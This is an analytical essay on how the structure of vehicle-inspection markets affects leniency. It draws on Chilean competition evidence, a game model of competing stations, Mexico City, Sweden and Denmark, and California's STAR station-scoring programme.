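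Cars can't plausibly account for a rise this large, because industry and home heating also produce fine particles. If vehicles caused 30% of the total, for example, their emissions would have to rise by 67% to raise the total by 20%. One extra firm can't do more damage than abolishing smog checks altogether, and Barahona and colleagues' own model predicts that abolishing them would leave vehicle emissions only 55.5% higher in Santiago, and 49.1% higher in the rest of the country, than if every market had a single operator.

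A typical new firm should have a far smaller effect. In the same model, vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31.3% higher with four or more competing firms than with a single operator. But most of the Chilean markets that gained a firm went from two firms to three, and Barahona and colleagues estimate that this raises pass rates by only about a tenth as much as going from one firm to four or more. Vehicle emissions should then rise by about 3%, and total fine particles by even less, because vehicles produce only some of them.

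The timing also doesn't fit pollution from wrongly passed cars. Owners have their cars inspected once a year, so dirty cars that wrongly pass should build up over about 12 months, and the air should stay dirtier for as long as pass rates stay high. Instead, particle levels were already clearly higher one quarter before the new firm opened, and the estimated increase fell back towards zero after two years. With only seven towns, a new factory or more wood burning in two or three of them could have produced this pattern. The extra passes probably did add some pollution, but the 20% figure should not be used to calculate how much.

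### The Chilean costs and benefits

The modelled rise in vehicle emissions doesn't depend on the air monitors. Barahona and colleagues used their estimates of how many extra cars pass because of competition. They assigned these cars the average hydrocarbon reading of cars that fail in single-operator markets, and accounted for how far cars of each age travel. The rise is 31.3% in Santiago and 18.6% in the rest of the country, where it is lower partly because many markets already have a single operator.

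The model assumes that every car that fails gets repaired and returns to good condition, so it can't be used to test whether repairs last. It also assumes that hydrocarbon readings represent all of a car's harmful emissions.

Barahona and colleagues valued the harm using an existing estimate of 7.1 cents a mile for Santiago, which they scaled down for the rest of the country. They took repair costs from California and adjusted them to $350 for Chile. The table gives their results per vehicle per year.

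| | Santiago | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from emissions with no smog checks | $1,146 | $692 |
| Harm under the current system | $968 | $551 |
| Harm with single operators everywhere | $737 | $464 |
| Cost of the current system | $50 | $54 |
| Cost with single operators everywhere | $69 | $69 |
| Benefit-cost ratio of the current system | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Benefit-cost ratio with single operators everywhere | 5.9 | 3.3 |

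These ratios compare each system with having no smog checks, but a government that already has a programme needs to know what the change would add. In Santiago, moving to a single operator would prevent another $231 of harm per vehicle for an extra $19, or about $12 of benefit for each extra dollar. Elsewhere, the benefit would be about $6 for each extra dollar.

Repairs could achieve as little as a twelfth of the assumed reduction in Santiago, or a sixth elsewhere, and the change would still pay for itself if everything else in the model is right. But errors in the same direction would multiply. If the harm per mile, the emissions saved by a repair and the time the repair lasts were each half of what the model assumes, the benefit would fall to about $1.50 per extra dollar in Santiago and $0.75 elsewhere.

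### Why accidents did not rise

The pass rate for safety checks rose by as much as the rate for smog checks. If the extra passes put defective cars on the roads, driving should have become more dangerous. Barahona and colleagues linked police records to each car's latest inspection. They found no clear change in the number of vehicles in accidents, or in how often a market had an accident involving mechanical failure, serious injury or death.

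They suggest that owners learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then fix it or drive more carefully. An owner has a strong reason to repair bad brakes even if the car passes, but little reason to repair a catalytic converter. In the formula, *q* is close to zero for brakes because failing the car changes little about what the owner does.

However, the test could have missed a modest effect, because mechanical defects cause few accidents and the analysis recorded only whether a market had at least one such accident in a given week. Even so, a government deciding whether to pay for stricter inspection should not count safety benefits without better evidence of them.

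### What to find out before paying for stricter inspection

A regulator should first find out what owners do after their cars fail. It can use number plates to see which cars return repaired, which pass elsewhere and which disappear from the register. Some owners may keep driving without passing. Chile's transport ministry estimates that roughly 10% of vehicles are on the road without a valid inspection, and stricter stations could raise that figure.

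The regulator also needs to measure how long repairs last. It could retest a random sample of repaired cars after three, 12 and 24 months, at stations that don't compete for customers. It should also retest some failed cars before they are repaired, because a car that fails on an unusually bad reading will tend to do better next time without any work. Otherwise the regulator would credit repairs with improvements that were due to chance.

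The value of a lasting repair then depends on the cars and where people drive them. Giguere's *Costly Inspections and Limited Abatement* (2017) examines a North Carolina proposal to end inspections in 29 counties and keep them in 19. The 29 were more rural, but people there drove their cars more intensively and more often failed to comply with the programme. He calculated that keeping inspections in the 29 and ending them in the 19 would have produced larger net benefits.

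If failed cars stay dirty or soon become dirty again, catching lenient inspectors will do little to improve air quality until repairs improve. Sanders and Sandler cite evidence that a seemingly simpler alternative, paying owners to scrap old cars, may only lead them to replace those cars slightly sooner.

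## How many inspectors to license, and who should choose them

Where failed cars get lasting repairs, a government can reduce leniency by watching competing stations more closely, or by changing the market so that leniency brings in less business. Changing the market means deciding how many firms may operate in an area, who picks them, and whether car owners may choose among them.

### A game between two stations

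Barahona and colleagues use a simple game to explain why two stations might both be lenient even though both would earn more by being honest. Every car in a town must have an inspection, and two firms own equal shares of the town's inspection lines. Each firm chooses to be honest or lenient. A lenient station passes every car, and owners know which stations are lenient. Four quantities determine the outcome:

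- *p* is the price of an inspection, less what it costs the station to carry out.
- *c* is the cost of cheating per car, meaning the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty.
- *l* is the number of inspection lines in the town.
- *g* is how much owners dislike queues.

Owners differ in the repair cost they expect from an honest inspection, which is the chance of failing multiplied by the repair bill. In the model, this expected cost is spread evenly across owners between 0 and 1. The two stations charge the same price, so an owner weighs the repair costs a lenient station would save against its longer queue.

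Suppose that *p* is 0.6, *l* is 2 and *g* is 1, so each station has one line. If one station is honest and the other lenient, the honest one keeps a third of the customers. An owner with an expected repair cost of one third is indifferent between the two. The lenient station would save that owner a third, but two thirds of the town queue there and only one third at the honest station, so the longer wait cancels out the saving. Owners of cleaner cars go to the honest station and everyone else goes to the lenient one.

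The table shows what one station earns, depending on its own choice, its rival's choice and the cost of cheating.

| Choice | Rival is honest | Rival is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lenient, *c* = 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Lenient, *c* = 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Lenient, *c* = 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

When *c* is 0.10, each station earns more by being lenient, whatever its rival does, so both are lenient and earn 0.25 each. If both were honest, they would earn 0.30 each, because each would still serve half the town without bearing the cost of cheating. But a station that became honest alone would see its profit fall to 0.20.

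A station with an honest rival gains from leniency if (0.6 − *c*) × 2/3 is more than 0.30, which means *c* is below 0.15. A station with a lenient rival gains from leniency if (0.6 − *c*) ÷ 2 is more than 0.20, which means *c* is below 0.20. When *c* is between these values, such as 0.16, a station does best by matching its rival, so universal honesty and universal leniency are both stable. When *c* is above 0.20, such as 0.25, honesty is always more profitable.

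A station in that middle range has to guess what its rival will do. If it thinks its rival is equally likely to be honest or lenient, it earns 0.25 on average by being honest and, with *c* at 0.16, about 0.257 by being lenient. Leniency is the less risky choice until *c* reaches about 0.171, even though both stations would do better if they could trust each other.

Barahona and colleagues conclude that competing firms fail to coordinate on honesty in practice. In the Chilean town of Vallenar, both firms settled at a higher pass rate than the first had when it was alone. Stations that compete for years might keep each other honest, since each could punish a lenient rival by becoming lenient too. But a station can't see its rival's tests, and a rise in the rival's pass rate might only mean that cars are cleaner.

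In Chile, *c* may have been low. Over ten years, the government cancelled three of the roughly 60 contracts outside Santiago for fraud, or about 0.5% a year. If every firm was cheating and a cancelled firm lost five years of business, the expected cost of cheating was about 2.5% of a firm's margin. In the worked example with two stations, honesty is stable only if that cost is at least 25% of the margin. But if only a tenth of firms were cheating, each of them faced ten times the risk, which would raise the expected cost to about 25%.

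In the game, leniency is also more tempting when stations have more capacity. With three lines instead of two, each station can take more of its rival's customers before queues deter them, and the lower boundary rises from 0.15 to 0.18. A smaller margin lowers the boundary because each extra customer is worth less. But if the main penalty is losing the licence, a smaller margin also makes the licence less valuable, and the two effects may cancel out.

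### Adding a third station

With three firms sharing the same two lines, universal honesty is stable only if *c* is above about 0.229. A station that turns lenient while its rivals stay honest goes from half the customers to two thirds if it has one rival, a gain of 33%, and from a third to 54% if it has two, a gain of 62%. With six firms, *c* must be above about 0.31, twice the threshold for two firms.

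A third station also makes a mixed market possible. When *c* is between about 0.185 and 0.24, one honest station can survive beside two lenient ones. It keeps about 23% of the customers, mostly owners of clean cars who want a short queue, and it avoids the cost of cheating. Two stations never settle into a mix of one honest and one lenient, because *c* would have to be both below 0.15 and above 0.20.

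In a town with two firms, a regulator can't infer honesty from similar pass rates, because the model predicts that both firms will be honest or both lenient. With three or more firms, a station that passes far more cars than its neighbours deserves attention. But the honest station attracts the cleanest cars, so raw pass rates will understate the difference in leniency.

The model leaves out some real choices. A station can be a little lenient instead of passing every vehicle, and owners can drive without a certificate or go to another town. The thresholds are therefore useful for seeing the direction of each change's effect, but a government can't use them to set a fine.

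### One operator chosen by tender

A firm that owns both stations earns 0.6 in total if it is honest and 0.6 − *c* if it is lenient, because every car comes to it either way. In the model, any risk of punishment therefore keeps it honest. The government can still make firms compete for the contract, as the Victorian reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed for public transport in London and Paris in 1859.

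Many governments have never set the number of inspection firms. Sweden, France, Britain, Japan, California and New York let any firm that meets the accreditation requirements open a station. Other governments hold tenders. According to Barahona and colleagues, Ireland has a single national operator, which charges the price it bid, while Portugal and most of Spain have a single operator in each local area, which charges a price the government sets. All three countries offer free retests under certain conditions.

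These countries show that single operators can run a national programme, but they provide little evidence that single operators are stricter than competing firms. One estimate puts the benefits of Spain's inspections in 2021 at about $1.6 billion, roughly a third of it from safety. That figure covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much would be lost if Spanish stations competed.

A single operator can run many stations. The inspection company DEKRA won all the diesel inspections in a programme in Guadalajara, Mexico, and planned six sites with 42 lanes (Willis, 2020, *DEKRA North America to launch Mexican vehicle inspection facilities*). A tender should specify where the stations must be, because an operator with no rivals could save money by closing the less busy ones. Habte (2018), in *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market*, estimated that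 Swedish car owners would pay 41 kronor, or 9% of the average price, to avoid driving one extra kilometre. At that rate, driving five kilometres further is as bad for them as a price rise of about 45%.

#### Tender prices

Bidders may ask for higher prices when the winner gets the whole market. Chile awards each contract to the lowest bidder that reaches a minimum technical score. The 59 contracts that Barahona and colleagues studied attracted an average of 2.9 bidders each, and the average winning price was about $18. Adjusted for firm, region and year, bids were about 4% lower for stations with four or five lines than for those with one or two. Larger contracts also tended to attract lower bids, but only one of those differences was statistically clear.

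This is reasonable evidence that inspecting more cars doesn't raise the cost of each inspection. It is weaker evidence about a tender for a large city, because the biggest contracts in the data had ten lines in total, whereas Santiago had 43 stations in 2023. No firm could win more than one contract in the same regional tender, so the data contain no bids for an entire city. At least a tenth of the contracts attracted only one bidder, so there was sometimes no competition for the market even at this small scale.

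Barahona and colleagues give two theoretical reasons to expect low bids. First, firms that expect to cheat will add the cost of cheating to their bids, so an honest market should be cheaper. Second, when bidders know each other's costs, dividing a market among several winners can help keep prices up, because each firm can settle for a share at a high price, whereas a firm that bids high in a winner-takes-all tender risks getting nothing. Economists have proved the second result only for two bidders, and it assumes they don't collude.

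The second tender may be harder than the first, because the existing operator already has buildings and trained staff, while a newcomer must find sites. Sweden dealt with a similar problem when it broke up its national inspection monopoly. The former monopoly had owned about three quarters of its stations, and in 2012 it sold 142 properties to a property firm for 470 million kronor, partly to put its competitors on an equal footing. A government starting a new programme could own the stations itself and lease them to whichever firm wins the contract.

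#### Service quality

Barahona and colleagues tested whether competition improves service at Chilean inspection stations, since a firm with no rivals has little reason to be quick or pleasant. They used a language model to sort officials' comments from 76,255 station visit reports into five problems: closed inspection lines, difficulty entering the station, poor cleaning, missing signs and faulty machines. None became less common after a rival opened, and difficulty entering the station may have become more common.

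However, each of these problems appeared in fewer than 5% of visits, so there was little room for improvement. The reports also don't cover what drivers may care about most, such as opening hours and queuing times. *Delegating environmental enforcement to private agents* (2024), another study of Chilean inspections, found that competition relaxed standards and increased pollution, but also improved service.

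The clearest change in Chile was the 26% fall in inspection time. Barahona and colleagues estimate that losing all of this saving would cost drivers about $3 per inspection, assuming that an owner spends an hour at the station, half of it waiting, and values the time at $12 an hour. This is a generous estimate of what better service was worth, because some of the time saved probably came from less careful testing. They attribute about $231 of harm per vehicle a year to competition in Santiago. Even if the true harm is a tenth of that, it is still several times the $3 saving.

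### What can go wrong with a single operator

Inspectors can take bribes even if their employer gains nothing from leniency. Barahona and colleagues accept this, and interpret honesty in their model as a station owner making the effort to stop bribery. In a competitive market, an owner might tolerate bribes because they attract customers. A single operator lacks that motive, but it has little to gain from paying for supervision unless officials are likely to catch its staff.

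Inspectors within a large station could also compete for bribes, much as separate garages would, if drivers can choose among them. The operator should therefore assign cars to inspectors at random. If the owner of the firm sells passes, having no rivals may at least limit the number sold, because the owner can charge more than competing sellers could, and fewer drivers would then find a bribe cheaper than a repair.

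A firm with no rivals could also fail clean cars so that it can charge for retests or extract bribes from their owners. Banning the firm from doing repairs and making retests free removes much of the incentive to fail cars for the fees. To protect themselves from demands for bribes, owners need somewhere to appeal, such as a referee station that the firm doesn't run.

It is also hard to punish the only inspector in town. In theory any penalty keeps a single operator honest, but only if the operator believes it will be imposed, and cancelling the contract would leave thousands of drivers with nowhere to get their cars inspected. Replacing the operator can also be slow. Chile gives a winning firm up to 24 months to open, and sometimes longer, and between 2015 and 2023 the government cancelled four contracts because the winners had not opened by their deadlines. A single operator that knows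 it is hard to replace may expect only a warning or a fine for an offence that would get a garage with many competitors closed.

A government can make its threat to cancel a contract more believable by awarding neighbouring areas to different firms, so that one can take over from another. Owning the station buildings would also help. With separate areas, officials can also check whether one operator passes more cars of the same age and model than another. The arrangement works only if drivers mostly stay in their own area. Chilean towns that gained a firm saw no clear rise in the number of inspections, so few drivers seem to have travelled there for an easy pass. In a large city, where the next district's station may be ten minutes away, separate operators would soon be competing again.

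The case for a single operator also depends on how much leniency the first rival causes, and only two Chilean towns went from one firm to two during the study. The April 2026 version of the Chilean paper claims that only a single operator can solve the problem. A newer version, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), makes the weaker claim that a single operator is effective in reducing pass rates. The evidence supports this claim better.

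### Assigning customers to stations

If closing competing firms is politically impossible, a government could keep them and assign each vehicle owner to a station. A station would then gain no customers by being lenient, and in the two-station game the result is the same as with a single operator. Assigning owners also leaves a second firm in place if the government has to shut the first.

Owners lose their choice of station, though. Someone assigned to a station near home might prefer one near work, and Habte's estimate suggests that owners mind travelling even a few extra kilometres. Chilean officials told Barahona and colleagues that such a restriction could be unconstitutional unless the government proved the public benefit was large enough.

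Tradable rights would restore some choice. Each car owner receives a right to use one station and may trade it for a right to use the other. An owner who lives in the north and works in the south can swap with someone in the opposite position. The number of rights for each station is fixed, so a lenient station inspects the same number of cars however many people want to use it. If people pay extra for its rights, the money goes to the owners who sell them. In the model, this is the best arrangement if trading costs nothing.

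Few people would negotiate a trade over an annual inspection that costs $12 to $30, as in Chile, but a central booking system could match swaps automatically. If rights to one station became unusually expensive, the regulator would have a clue that the station might be lenient, though a convenient location could also raise the price. Tradable rights would not stop an inspector from taking bribes, and owners of dirty cars could reach that inspector more easily than under a fixed assignment.

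The other option is to make owners pay the government a fee for using a different station. A small fee does not discourage leniency, because it keeps some owners of dirty cars from going to the lenient station but stops an equal number of owners from leaving it for the honest one. Only a larger fee reduces the lenient station's gain.

The worked example shows how large the fee might have to be. Suppose *c* is 0.10 and nobody values the convenience of the other station at more than 0.1. Without a fee, a lenient station with an honest rival gets 67% of the customers. With a fee of 0.6, it gets 60% and earns 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, the same as it would by staying honest. The fee must therefore be as large as the station's whole margin on an inspection. When both stations are honest, a fee that large would stop all switching, because nobody would pay 0.6 for a convenience worth at most 0.1.

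Barahona and colleagues acknowledge that an effective fee may stop all switching. They suggest making the fee depend on whether the car fails its first inspection. This could discourage owners from taking a failed car to an easier station, as many seem to do in California. It would not deter owners who go to a lenient station first.

### Test-only stations in Mexico City

Banning inspectors from doing repairs is a milder reform that removes the most obvious conflict of interest. *Emission Control*, a World Bank paper by Kojima and Bacon (2001), describes how Mexico City moved a programme that had suffered from widespread evasion to large private test-only centres. Kojima and Bacon judged that the programme by then worked well and offered lessons for other developing countries.

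Later evidence is much less favourable. *Evaluation of the Vehicle Inspection/Maintenance Program in the Metropolitan Area* tested 108 cars in a laboratory before and after their official inspections. The laboratory results differed greatly from those on the official certificates, and audits found poorly maintained instruments and dynamometers at the test-only centres. The study estimated that the programme reduced carbon monoxide by only about 4%. Faulty machines can produce wrong readings without any dishonesty, but Oliva found signs of donor cars at most centres in 2003, which faulty machines don't explain.

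The reform may still have been an improvement, because a few dozen large centres are easier to supervise than hundreds of small garages, and evasion may have been even worse before. But the centres still competed for drivers who wanted to pass, and their technicians could take bribes. Bans on repairs in Chile and Sweden did not stop pass rates from rising with competition either. A ban on repairs is worth having, but it doesn't replace decisions about how many inspectors to license and who chooses them.

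Mexico City changed its programme again after a smog emergency in March 2016, when officials issued the first air quality alert in 13 years. A car that failed inspection had to stay off the road at least one day a week, so owners had a strong reason to want a pass. AFP's *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016) reports that from July inspectors had to read the on-board computer of cars made after 2006, about two thirds of the cars in the capital. Older cars still had a tailpipe test, but with central monitoring to stop inspectors from manipulating it. Environmental officials were also to visit the centres.

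These changes were meant to make cheating harder, but they left the centres' customers and incentives the same. It is hard to tell whether they worked. The International Transport Forum's *Strategies for Mitigating Air Pollution in Mexico City* notes more ozone alerts in 2016 and 2017, but the city had tightened the limits that trigger an alert, so the increase doesn't show that inspections had failed. The report recommends that the city consolidate its use of on-board checks.

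The reform was also easy to weaken. The city government that took office in December 2018 dropped the tailpipe test and kept the on-board one. Mexico News Daily's *Elimination of a vehicle emissions test triggers legal action against city* reports that two legal experts took the city to court, arguing that the change let dirtier cars stay in use. The two tests detect different problems, so using both makes cheating harder.

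More recent measurements suggest that rules alone don't determine how strict an inspection is. Mexico City and the neighbouring State of Mexico have the same inspection requirements, but the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024) found that older cars registered in the State of Mexico had higher emissions. Those from model years 1994 to 2005 made up 7% of the vehicles sampled but produced 25% to 42% of the emissions, depending on the pollutant. The ICCT suggests checking whether the two authorities run their inspections the same way. Differences in how owners use and maintain their cars could also explain part of the gap.

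### How Sweden and Denmark ended their monopolies

Sweden did the opposite of the Chilean proposal and opened its inspection market to competition in 2010. Its parliament had expected lower prices, more choice and higher quality, with safety and environmental standards kept high, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). The results were mixed, according to the audit findings reprinted in the Swedish government's reply, *Riksrevisionens rapport om omregleringen av besiktningsmarknaden för fordon* (2021).

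| | 2010 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection stations | 186 | 526 |
| Cars per station | 23,279 | 9,274 |
| Price of a full inspection (2010 = 100) | 100 | 156 |
| Consumer prices (2010 = 100) | 100 | 110 |
| Share of cars that failed | 29% | 24% |

The inflation-adjusted price of an inspection rose by about 42%. The auditors suggest that longer opening hours and the many new stations raised costs. Each station had 60% fewer cars over which to spread the cost of its building and equipment. Swedish firms seem to have competed more on location and convenience than on price. In the two-station game, this spare capacity would also make leniency more tempting, because a station with short queues can take more customers from its rival.

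Access improved for most drivers but worsened for some. In 2020 the state-owned company withdrew mobile stations that had served seven places for a few weeks a year. The average distance to the nearest station rose from 26 to 76 kilometres for the 9,600 owners who had depended on them. A tender could have required the operator to keep serving these places.

Three companies created from the break-up of Sweden's monopoly each still had about a quarter of the inspections in 2019. Denmark opened its market in 2005, privatised the state monopoly and abolished maximum prices in 2007, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Danish motor vehicle inspection market*. Its reform attracted far more newcomers than Sweden's. The Swedish auditors counted 55 Danish inspection firms in 2005 and 162 in 2013, compared with eight that inspected cars in Sweden.

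The Danish authority commissioned an evaluation of the reform from the consumer's perspective. That works reasonably well for judging prices and convenience but poorly for judging strictness, because drivers are satisfied when their dirty cars pass. A government evaluating such a reform should also retest a sample of the cars that passed.

Sweden's failure rate may have fallen because inspectors became more lenient, because cars improved, or because of rule changes, including one in 2018 that affected the environmental checks. The auditors therefore declined to judge whether quality had improved. Estimates that compare Swedish stations with more and fewer rivals suggest that competition explains some of the fall, but the national figures can't show how much.

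Supervision also declined as the market grew. The Swedish Transport Agency carried out 79 spot checks in 2012, 46 of them on site, and seven in 2018, one of them on site. By 2020 a single employee was doing work that had once taken the equivalent of five and a half. The agency also had no power to punish firms. A separate accreditation body, Swedac, could withdraw a station's accreditation, but it could not get the Transport Agency's inspection results because the agency considered them confidential.

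The Swedish government accepted that prices had not met parliament's expectations and promised to improve supervision, but it disputed that fewer spot checks meant the agency was failing in its duty. It argued that the agency should mainly monitor how the market works, which the agency did partly through annual reports. *Rapport om fordonsbesiktningsmarknaden 2024* (Andersson, Bahaddin and colleagues, 2025) still describes the agency's annual report as part of its supervision. Such reports can track prices and distances to stations, but they won't reveal a station that passes dirty cars unless someone also tests the cars.

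The Swedish reform is still disputed. Tankesmedjan Tiden's *Bilprovningen* (2026), a report from a Social Democratic think tank, compares Sweden with Norway and Finland. It describes Norway as having private inspection under strong state control, and Finland as having competition with clear follow-up. Both countries allow repair garages to inspect cars. The think tank has a political interest in criticising the reform, and its descriptions of these systems don't measure how lenient they are. But the comparison suggests that a government planning to add competitors should budget for more supervision, whereas Sweden budgeted for less.

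### Choosing a structure for a given market

In a small or isolated town, a single operator chosen by tender is probably the best choice. The median Chilean market outside Santiago has about 40,000 vehicles, and few drivers can easily go elsewhere. A second firm would duplicate equipment without adding much convenience. The contract should fix station locations, opening hours and a maximum waiting time. It should also bar the operator from repairing vehicles, make retests free and specify who takes over if the government cancels the contract.

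Dividing a large city into districts with one operator each would remove competition only if owners had to use their own district's station. If one firm served the whole city, the government would find it very hard to dismiss. Assigning customers to stations, through a booking system that allows swaps, is more attractive here. The idea is untested, so a city should try it in a few districts first and compare the emissions of cars that pass there with those of cars that pass elsewhere.

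A government that already licenses thousands of garages will probably gain more from better monitoring than from licensing fewer firms, unless it is willing to restrict drivers' choice of station. Moving California to single operators would take inspection work away from about 6,800 stations, and the gain would probably be smaller and less certain than in Chile because so many of California's cars are newer. Cutting the number of stations in each town from ten to five would cause much of the same disruption, and every driver could still threaten to go elsewhere.

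## How to monitor competing inspectors

A government that keeps competing stations has to make leniency cost them more than it earns. A station that cares only about money will be honest if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from leniency

In a hypothetical example, leniency brings a garage an extra $10,000 a year, and losing its licence would cost it $200,000 in future profit. The garage will stay honest only if leniency raises its yearly chance of losing the licence by more than 5 percentage points. If the owner plans to close soon and has only $20,000 of future profit to lose, the increase must be more than 50 points.

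Regulators usually start with statistics, because they already hold the inspection records and can check every station cheaply. They can then send undercover cars to the stations that look worst, change the test to give inspectors less influence over it, and measure cars' emissions away from the station.

### How California scores its stations

California's STAR programme, which began in 2013, gives extra business to stations with good records. The state requires some cars, mainly those built before 2000 and newer ones that seem likely to fail, to be inspected at STAR stations. Joining is voluntary, but these cars accounted for a third of all first tests in 2025. About half of the state's stations belonged to the programme, and they carried out 83% of first tests.

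The Bureau of Automotive Repair scores each station in two ways. Every quarter it compares the station's failure rate on first tests with the statewide rate for similar cars. Under the California Code of Regulations, similar cars must share at least the same make, model year and engine size, and the comparison also accounts for mileage, the time since the last pass and the result of the previous first test. A STAR station must fail at least half as many cars as expected. It must also keep its rates of aborted and restarted tests below 125% of the average for similar cars, which limits how often an inspector can discard a bad run.

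These quarterly checks don't detect donor cars, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Best practices for improving STAR scores*. The bureau therefore also gives each station a follow-up score, based on how the cars it passed do at their next inspection, usually two years later and often at a different station. If the station passed dirty cars that stayed dirty, more of its cars than expected should fail that next inspection. The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 is better than average.

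The two measures can disagree sharply. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Station Report Card* for one test-only station in the summer of 2026 gives these results:

| Measure | Average for similar cars | Minimum | This station | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on first tests | 9.90% | 4.95% | 6.88% | Pass |
| Follow-up score | 0.50 | 0.40 to join | 0.00 | Fail |

The station failed about 70% as many cars as expected, well above the minimum. But the cars it had passed in the previous cycle did so badly at their next inspection that it got the lowest possible follow-up score.

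In an invented example, a station passed 400 cars two years ago. Based on similar cars, 90% of them, or 360, should pass on the first try at their next inspection, but only 340 do. Chance typically moves the number by about 6 in either direction (√(400 × 0.9 × 0.1)), so a shortfall of 20 is very unlikely to be bad luck. If the score is the probability that an average station would do this badly or worse, this station scores about 0.0004, which rounds to 0.00. A station with 40 cars and the same 85% pass rate would score about 0.15, because a shortfall of two cars could easily be chance.

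The Bureau of Automotive Repair's formula may differ from the one in the example, but its *STAR Program FAQ* describes the same effect, in which the busier of two stations equally far below average gets the lower score. The score therefore measures how confident the bureau can be that a station is worse than average, and is only a weak guide to how many dirty cars it passed. With the example's formula, a tenth of average stations would also score below 0.10 by chance. A low score is a good reason to send an undercover car to a station, but a low score alone doesn't justify closing it.

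### What a low score costs

Inspectors have follow-up scores too. *Section 3392.3* of the California Code of Regulations lets the bureau suspend a station's STAR certification if the station hires an inspector who scores below 0.40 or keeps one who scores below 0.10. A suspended station loses directed cars but can still inspect others. Directed cars make up about 40% of an average STAR station's first tests, so the station stands to lose about that share of its fees. The bureau can impose this penalty without proving fraud.

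A station's score is also slow to reflect changes in how it inspects. Cars come back only every two years, so a station that starts passing dirty cars today can keep a good score until those cars return. A station that improves may wait just as long for its score to recover, and inspections from more than three years ago can still count. Annual inspections would shorten the delay, but owners would pay for twice as many tests.

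The delay seems to make the score much less useful. In the Bureau of Automotive Repair's previous performance report, the share of cars failing at the roadside ranged from 13% to 41%, depending on the score of the station that had last passed them. The range is much narrower in the 2026 report. The bureau explains that it used to apply the scores in force when it wrote the report, and now applies those in force when each car was tested. The later scores probably better reflected how a station was inspecting when it passed the roadside cars, because they were based on cars it passed around then. A regulator deciding which stations to audit today has only scores based on earlier inspections.

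Even so, cars from high-scoring stations fail roadside tests less often. Sanders and Sandler's work on air pollution also supports this kind of score. They found that re-inspecting older cars at low-scoring stations had no effect on air quality.

The STAR label is a weaker guide. Reviewers from the University of California, Riverside noted that the average follow-up score was 0.479 at STAR stations and 0.477 at the others. The bureau attributed the small difference to the small number of other stations in the analysis, but there were 766 of them, and a small sample makes an average less precise without pulling it towards the other group's. The STAR programme also includes half of all stations, so owners of directed cars have plenty of choice, and STAR stations still compete with each other for customers who want to pass.

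### How stations get round the scores

Inspectors can raise their failure rate without becoming stricter. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021) describes inspectors who regularly failed cars and then fraudulently passed them straight afterwards. The customer still got a certificate, and the station's record looked stricter. The extra failures also raised the statewide average, which made it harder for honest stations to reach the minimum, then 75% of the expected rate. The bureau responded by lowering the minimum to 50% from July 2022. That protected honest stations, but it also let lenient ones fail fewer cars and still meet the minimum. Under the old rule, the station in the table would have needed a failure rate of 7.43% and would have fallen short on that measure too.

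New stations have no follow-up score, and some operators exploited this by opening one with new inspectors and committing fraud. Since 2022, a new station has needed an inspector with a score of at least 0.40 to join STAR. Stations could also remove a low-scoring inspector, leave the programme and quickly rejoin, so the bureau now makes them wait six months.

A station can still meet the follow-up requirement by replacing inspectors. Under the rules in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Certification*, it needs only for each current inspector to score at least 0.40, whatever the station's own score. The station in the table added inspectors with scores of 0.51 and 0.76 in late August 2026, and within two days removed one who had scored 0.00. Its certification was still under review. The change may have been a sincere attempt to improve. But the new inspectors' scores are based on cars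 they passed years earlier, and Pierce and Snyder found that when inspectors change jobs, their pass rates move some way towards their new employer's.

Repeat business can also inflate a lenient station's score. If the owner of a dirty car returns to the station and passes again, the second wrong pass makes the first look correct. The bureau could reduce this problem by counting only follow-up tests done at other stations, or by sending a random sample of each station's customers to a different station for their next inspection.

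The bureau's 2026 report also suggests publicising station scores, but an owner whose car is likely to fail could use low scores to find a lenient inspector. Publishing which stations are certified, while sharing exact scores only with the stations and the regulator, would reveal less about which stations are lenient.

### Why comparisons fail when every station is lenient

Both of California's scores compare a station with other stations, so they can detect one that is more lenient than the rest but can't detect leniency that all of them share. Suppose 15% of cars should fail and every station passes half of those dirty cars. The average failure rate is then 7.5%, and a station with that rate looks normal. A station could fail only 3.75%, a quarter of the true rate, and still reach the STAR minimum. The follow-up score has the same flaw, because dirty cars will also pass their next inspection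 at the usual inflated rate.

A regulator can avoid this by taking the expected failure rate from independent tests. In California in 2024 and 2025, stations failed about 15% of 25-year-old cars, while officials at the roadside failed 34%. Half the station rate is 7.5%, but half the roadside rate is 17%, which is higher than the average station's failure rate. To be fair to stations, the bureau would first have to subtract the effect of owners' early repairs.

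### Whether California's inspections have improved

Roadside tests are also the best available check on whether this monitoring works. The roadside failure rate fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair, while the rate at stations stayed roughly constant. If stations failed about 7% of vehicles throughout, the gap between the two rates narrowed from about 12 percentage points to 7. Hubbard reported a gap of 20 points in the early 1990s, but for older cars and a different test.

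The improvement seems to have stalled, since the roadside rate was also about 14% in 2022 and 2023. The latest sample may be missing some of the dirtiest cars. The table compares that sample with the previous one, using only cars that had been inspected within the past year.

| Result of the car's last first test | Failed at roadside, 2022–23 | Failed at roadside, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, then passed | 30% of 345 cars | 65% of 125 cars |
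| Passed | 13% of 6,167 cars | 14% of 25,148 cars |

Cars that had failed and then passed made up 5.3% of the earlier sample but 0.5% of the later one. The bureau expects this group to keep shrinking as more owners make repairs before the test. Such repairs can't explain a tenfold fall, because the failure rate at stations hardly changed, and 6.8% of the cars in the inspection records had failed and then passed.

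The overall rate of 14% is still right if the bureau mistakenly counted most of these cars as first-time passes, but too low if the roadside teams missed them. Restoring these cars to 6.8% of the sample would raise the rate to about 15% if 30% of them fail, or 17% if 65% do. The sample also seems to include too few cars from suspect stations. Only 5.1% came from stations with a follow-up score below 0.10, compared with 20.4% of cars in the inspection records. So the gap has probably narrowed since 2018, but by less than in the headline figures.

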